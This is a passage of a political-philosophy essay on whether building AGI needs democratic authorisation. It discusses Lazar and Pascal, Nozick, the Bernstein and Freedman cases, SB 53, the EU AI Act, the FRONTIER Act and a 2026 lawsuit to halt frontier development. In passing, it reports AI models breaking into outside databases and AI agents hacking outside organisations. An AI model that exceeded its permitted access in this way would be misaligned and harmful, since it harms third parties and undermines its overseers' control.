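Most AI laws regulate how companies build AI and assume that companies may build it. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that the public should first decide whether it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. By AGI they mean a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a median human. Such a system could change everyone's economy, politics and culture, yet a few people at a few companies are deciding to build it. Lazar and Pascal deny that a company board, even one set up to serve the public interest, can represent everyone affected, because investors who put in billions will eventually set its agenda. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose not to pursue.

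Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, supplies the theory behind this demand. Power over other people raises objections from freedom, equality and collective self-determination, even when someone uses it well. To answer them fully, the power must meet three standards:

- *What:* people use it for justified ends.
- *How:* they follow proper procedures, such as consistency, explanation and a chance to contest decisions.
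- *Who:* the people using it have the authority to do so.

Lazar's example of the third standard is contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Phone apps that recorded who had met whom worked well only with a system designed by Google and Apple. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into health officials' own tracing. Lazar thinks that even if the companies struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democracies.

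Good procedures can't make up for a failure on the third standard. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) describes the Oversight Board Meta created, which works much like a court and gives reasons for its rulings on users' posts. This may make Meta's decisions less arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why Meta should have so much power over public debate. Abiri is writing about legitimacy in Weber's sense, meaning what the public accepts as rightful, but the point also holds for moral authority.

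### Whether being affected gives people a right to decide

Demands for public approval often rest on the idea that people should have a say in whatever greatly affects them. Nozick gives a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will shape all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Inventors are in a similar position to the woman. The printing press changed politics and religion across Europe, but its makers didn't need a public vote to build it.

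Supporters of public approval therefore need to say which effects matter. If AGI takes people's jobs, it affects them as a successful competitor does, and they normally have no right to stop a competitor. The legislature can still help them, for example by taxing the gains.

If AGI might kill people, they have a claim not to bear that danger, and the claim does not depend on a vote. But people disagree about how much risk is worth running for new medicines, and no individual can set the limit for everyone else. Waldron's argument covers this kind of disagreement, and the disagreement is the best reason to want a public decision before companies build AGI.

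Lazar and Pascal's most distinctive worry is that AGI would govern. Because it would be better than people at making and enforcing rules, they expect institutions to hand it more and more decisions until democracy exists in name only. The public surely has a right to decide who governs it. But a legislature could let companies build the system and use that right later, by forbidding agencies to give such decisions to machines. Lazar and Pascal reply that people who rely on automation predictably fail to use the controls they have. If so, a legislature would have reason to act early. Nobody knows how quickly institutions would come to rely on AGI, so it is unclear whether a legislature would have to act before anyone starts building it.

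In a free society, people may normally do what the law doesn't forbid, so developers remain free to act if the legislature has passed no law. A rule that they must wait for public approval would reverse this default, much as the permit provision does. A legislature may impose such a rule on a well-defined and dangerous kind of system, but "transformative AI" is too vague for this purpose, because the translation company couldn't tell whether its model counted.

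### People in other countries

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If Congress voted to approve AGI and the system killed people everywhere, 96% of those at risk would have had no say in electing the lawmakers who approved it. The vote could be a reply to Americans who complained that nobody asked them, but not to people in other countries, such as Kenya.

A national democracy has more authority to refuse a worldwide risk than to accept one, so a vote to ban AGI is easier to defend to foreigners than a vote to allow it. A country does not need permission from people abroad to stop its own laboratories from endangering them. A ban might deprive those people of a cure that AGI would have found, but they usually had no right to that cure.

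Foreign developers can be fined under laws they had no say in making. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that people whom a state coerces are entitled to a say, even if they live outside it. He was writing about border controls, but the same reasoning would apply to a laboratory in Seoul that faces European fines. The laboratory's complaint is modest, because it can avoid the fines by not selling in Europe. Its complaint would be much stronger if Europe tried to fine it for models that it trained and used only in South Korea. Europe would then have to justify the fine as a way of preventing harm.

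### How constitutions limit licensing

Constitutions turn some of these moral limits into law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US courts might treat compulsory approval of AI models. Mark and Scher favour such controls and think Congress could enact a lawful version.

Mark and Scher begin with free speech. In the 1990s, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal court accepted that programmers use source code to communicate with each other, though the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model,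 as an extension of those people's own speech.

They expect a ban on publishing AI research to face a much harder test than a licence to release models. To justify the ban, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A licensing scheme can survive if it has the right procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision by officials and prompt review by the courts. If courts applied that standard to models, a backlog that kept the translation company waiting for 18 months would be a legal problem as well as a moral one.

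Mark and Scher worry more about administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance. An existing agency would therefore struggle to justify licensing frontier models under an old statute. Even under a new statute, the usual rulemaking process may take longer than a generation of models lasts.

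They consider due process a minor obstacle, but advise lawmakers to define what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. American law gives licence holders stronger procedural protection than applicants, so the translation company would have less protection in court than its moral claim seems to deserve.

The example law's content provision would probably be the hardest to defend in court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Courts would probably uphold the levy, since Congress has wide power to tax. Neither result would settle the moral question, though the legal reason for rejecting the content provision is much like the reason Christiano's theory gives. Waldron would add that striking down a statute lets a few unelected judges overrule millions of voters.

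### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislatures have tried to limit AI regulation by statute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to any state or local action, including a permit, that restricts the lawful private use of computing and infringes rights to property or expression. Such an action must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Examples in the Act include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and preventing nuisances from data centres.

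This resembles the private-person test because it requires a serious purpose and no milder means. If Montana's agencies tried to adopt the example law by regulation, the testing provision might meet this standard, but a rule that served domestic users first would have difficulty doing so. The Act limits counties and agencies but has no effect on federal law. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it. The legislature also declared that the state's constitution already includes the right. If courts agree, the limit would bind future legislatures too.

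The Act has already restricted local voters. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports on a planned 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County. More than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of county voters to approve any such project. The county's commissioners did not know whether the Act allowed this requirement, and according to News From The States they voted unanimously to ask a court.

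Both sides can claim to speak for the people, because the legislature represents the whole state and the county's residents will live beside the data centre. A two-thirds rule would let just over a third of the voters block a project that the rest wanted, which is hard to defend by Waldron's standard of equal weight. Theories of democracy cover how a group should vote in much more detail than which group should vote.

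Other states have been slower to follow. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records that a similar bill passed the state's House, but the Senate sent it for further study in May 2026. The House had rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject in January. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* lists similar bills in Ohio and South Carolina. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reports that the council, which drafts model laws for state legislators, promotes its own version and warns that broad licensing could keep newcomers out.

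### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has a clear democratic origin. The legislature passed it, the governor signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It requires frontier-model developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, but they don't need permission to train or release models.

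*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed, so the law first requires companies to produce evidence. In its first year, the danger became less hypothetical as AI models broke into outside databases. New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published plans must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

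California needs only modest authority to enforce SB 53, because most of the law's requirements help to prevent harm and the translation company would probably be too small to fall under its main duties. The state would need a stronger democratic justification if it went on to block model releases, because many of the models' users live outside California.

### The EU AI Act

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from the member states' elected governments approved it in May. Few statutes on AI have a better claim to democratic authority over Europeans. Critics of the EU would reply that voters can't easily remove the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

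Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine suppliers of the models a year later. In one of the Act's first hard tests, the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report linked in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. If it doesn't, the 2024 vote gives the Office no authority to punish them, and the EU would have to legislate again.

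### Federal bills

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The bill covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would also have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

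On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

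A federal law that overrode SB 53 would replace the judgement of Californians with that of a larger public that includes them. This is usually acceptable for dangers that cross state borders. It is harder to justify if Congress removes the state's rule and puts nothing in its place. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to stop state rules for three years, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

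### An executive without a new statute

Although a president is also elected, his orders do not have the same authority as a statute, because voters choose a president to fill an office with limited powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. Statutes also have more moral authority because the losing side in a legislature takes part in the debate and the vote, whereas people who lose an argument inside the White House may never learn that it took place.

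Executive Order 14409 and the export-control directive against Anthropic relied on existing powers, and the dispute is over whether those powers extend that far. The administration's campaign against state AI laws is a clearer case. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge the laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes further attempts to override them through a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. The president may ask courts to enforce existing federal law, but he has no democratic authority to impose a ban that senators had just rejected almost unanimously.

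### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is harm to the health or comfort of the public. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant by 13 November.

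Florida also asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. After that filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight states sued the company in October, and Florida's motion was still pending in November.

A court does well on Lazar's second standard because both sides present evidence in public, the judge gives reasons, and the loser can appeal. If the plaintiffs prove that particular projects are likely to kill people, the judge can stop those projects without special democratic authority, since preventing harm is enough to justify the order.

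The third standard is the difficulty. The complaint includes developing AGI at all among the practices it calls unlawful, whether or not a particular project is dangerous. California's legislators wrote the law on unfair business practices for commerce in general, and when they addressed frontier AI in SB 53, they chose disclosure over a ban. A judge who used the older law to freeze the whole industry would be making a decision that the legislature had the chance to make and did not. The plaintiffs can correctly answer that SB 53 never gave anyone permission to endanger the public, but that supports an order against dangerous projects, not a general freeze.

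### Four failures to look for

Some measures have the look of democratic lawmaking without its authority. The table checks the five routes for three common failures.

| Route | Statute | Published criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | State courts |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if Congress passes it | Yes, in the bill | Depends on the final text |
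| Federal pre-release review | None of its own | No | No published process |
| November lawsuit | A general one | Broad legal standards | Higher courts |

Without a statute, officials can still stop a serious and immediate danger, as anyone may, but they can't claim that the public has settled a disagreement in their favour. An emergency order should therefore expire unless the legislature confirms it.

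De Mooy notes that roughly 100 organisations have early access to restricted American models, but the government has never published its criteria for choosing them. Without those criteria, voters can't judge the policy, and a firm left off the list can't tell whether officials treated it as an equal. De Mooy suggests that if officials repeatedly fail to report on the reviews, the programme should end unless Congress renews it.

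Democratic lawmaking gives a state less authority when people cannot appeal its decisions, because majorities and officials both make mistakes about individual cases. The translation company has much more reason to wait for its permit if an independent body will hear its evidence next month.

A measure can lack democratic authority because officials use it for a purpose other than the stated one. This failure is the hardest to detect because the measure may rest on a valid statute. One sign is a penalty unrelated to the danger. Trump's December 2025 order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal fund that Congress had created to expand internet access. Another sign is an exemption that the stated purpose can't explain, such as an exemption for domestic firms in a safety rule. Legislators who vote for a safety law authorise officials to use it for safety, so officials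 who use its permit provision to protect a favoured company can't appeal to that vote.
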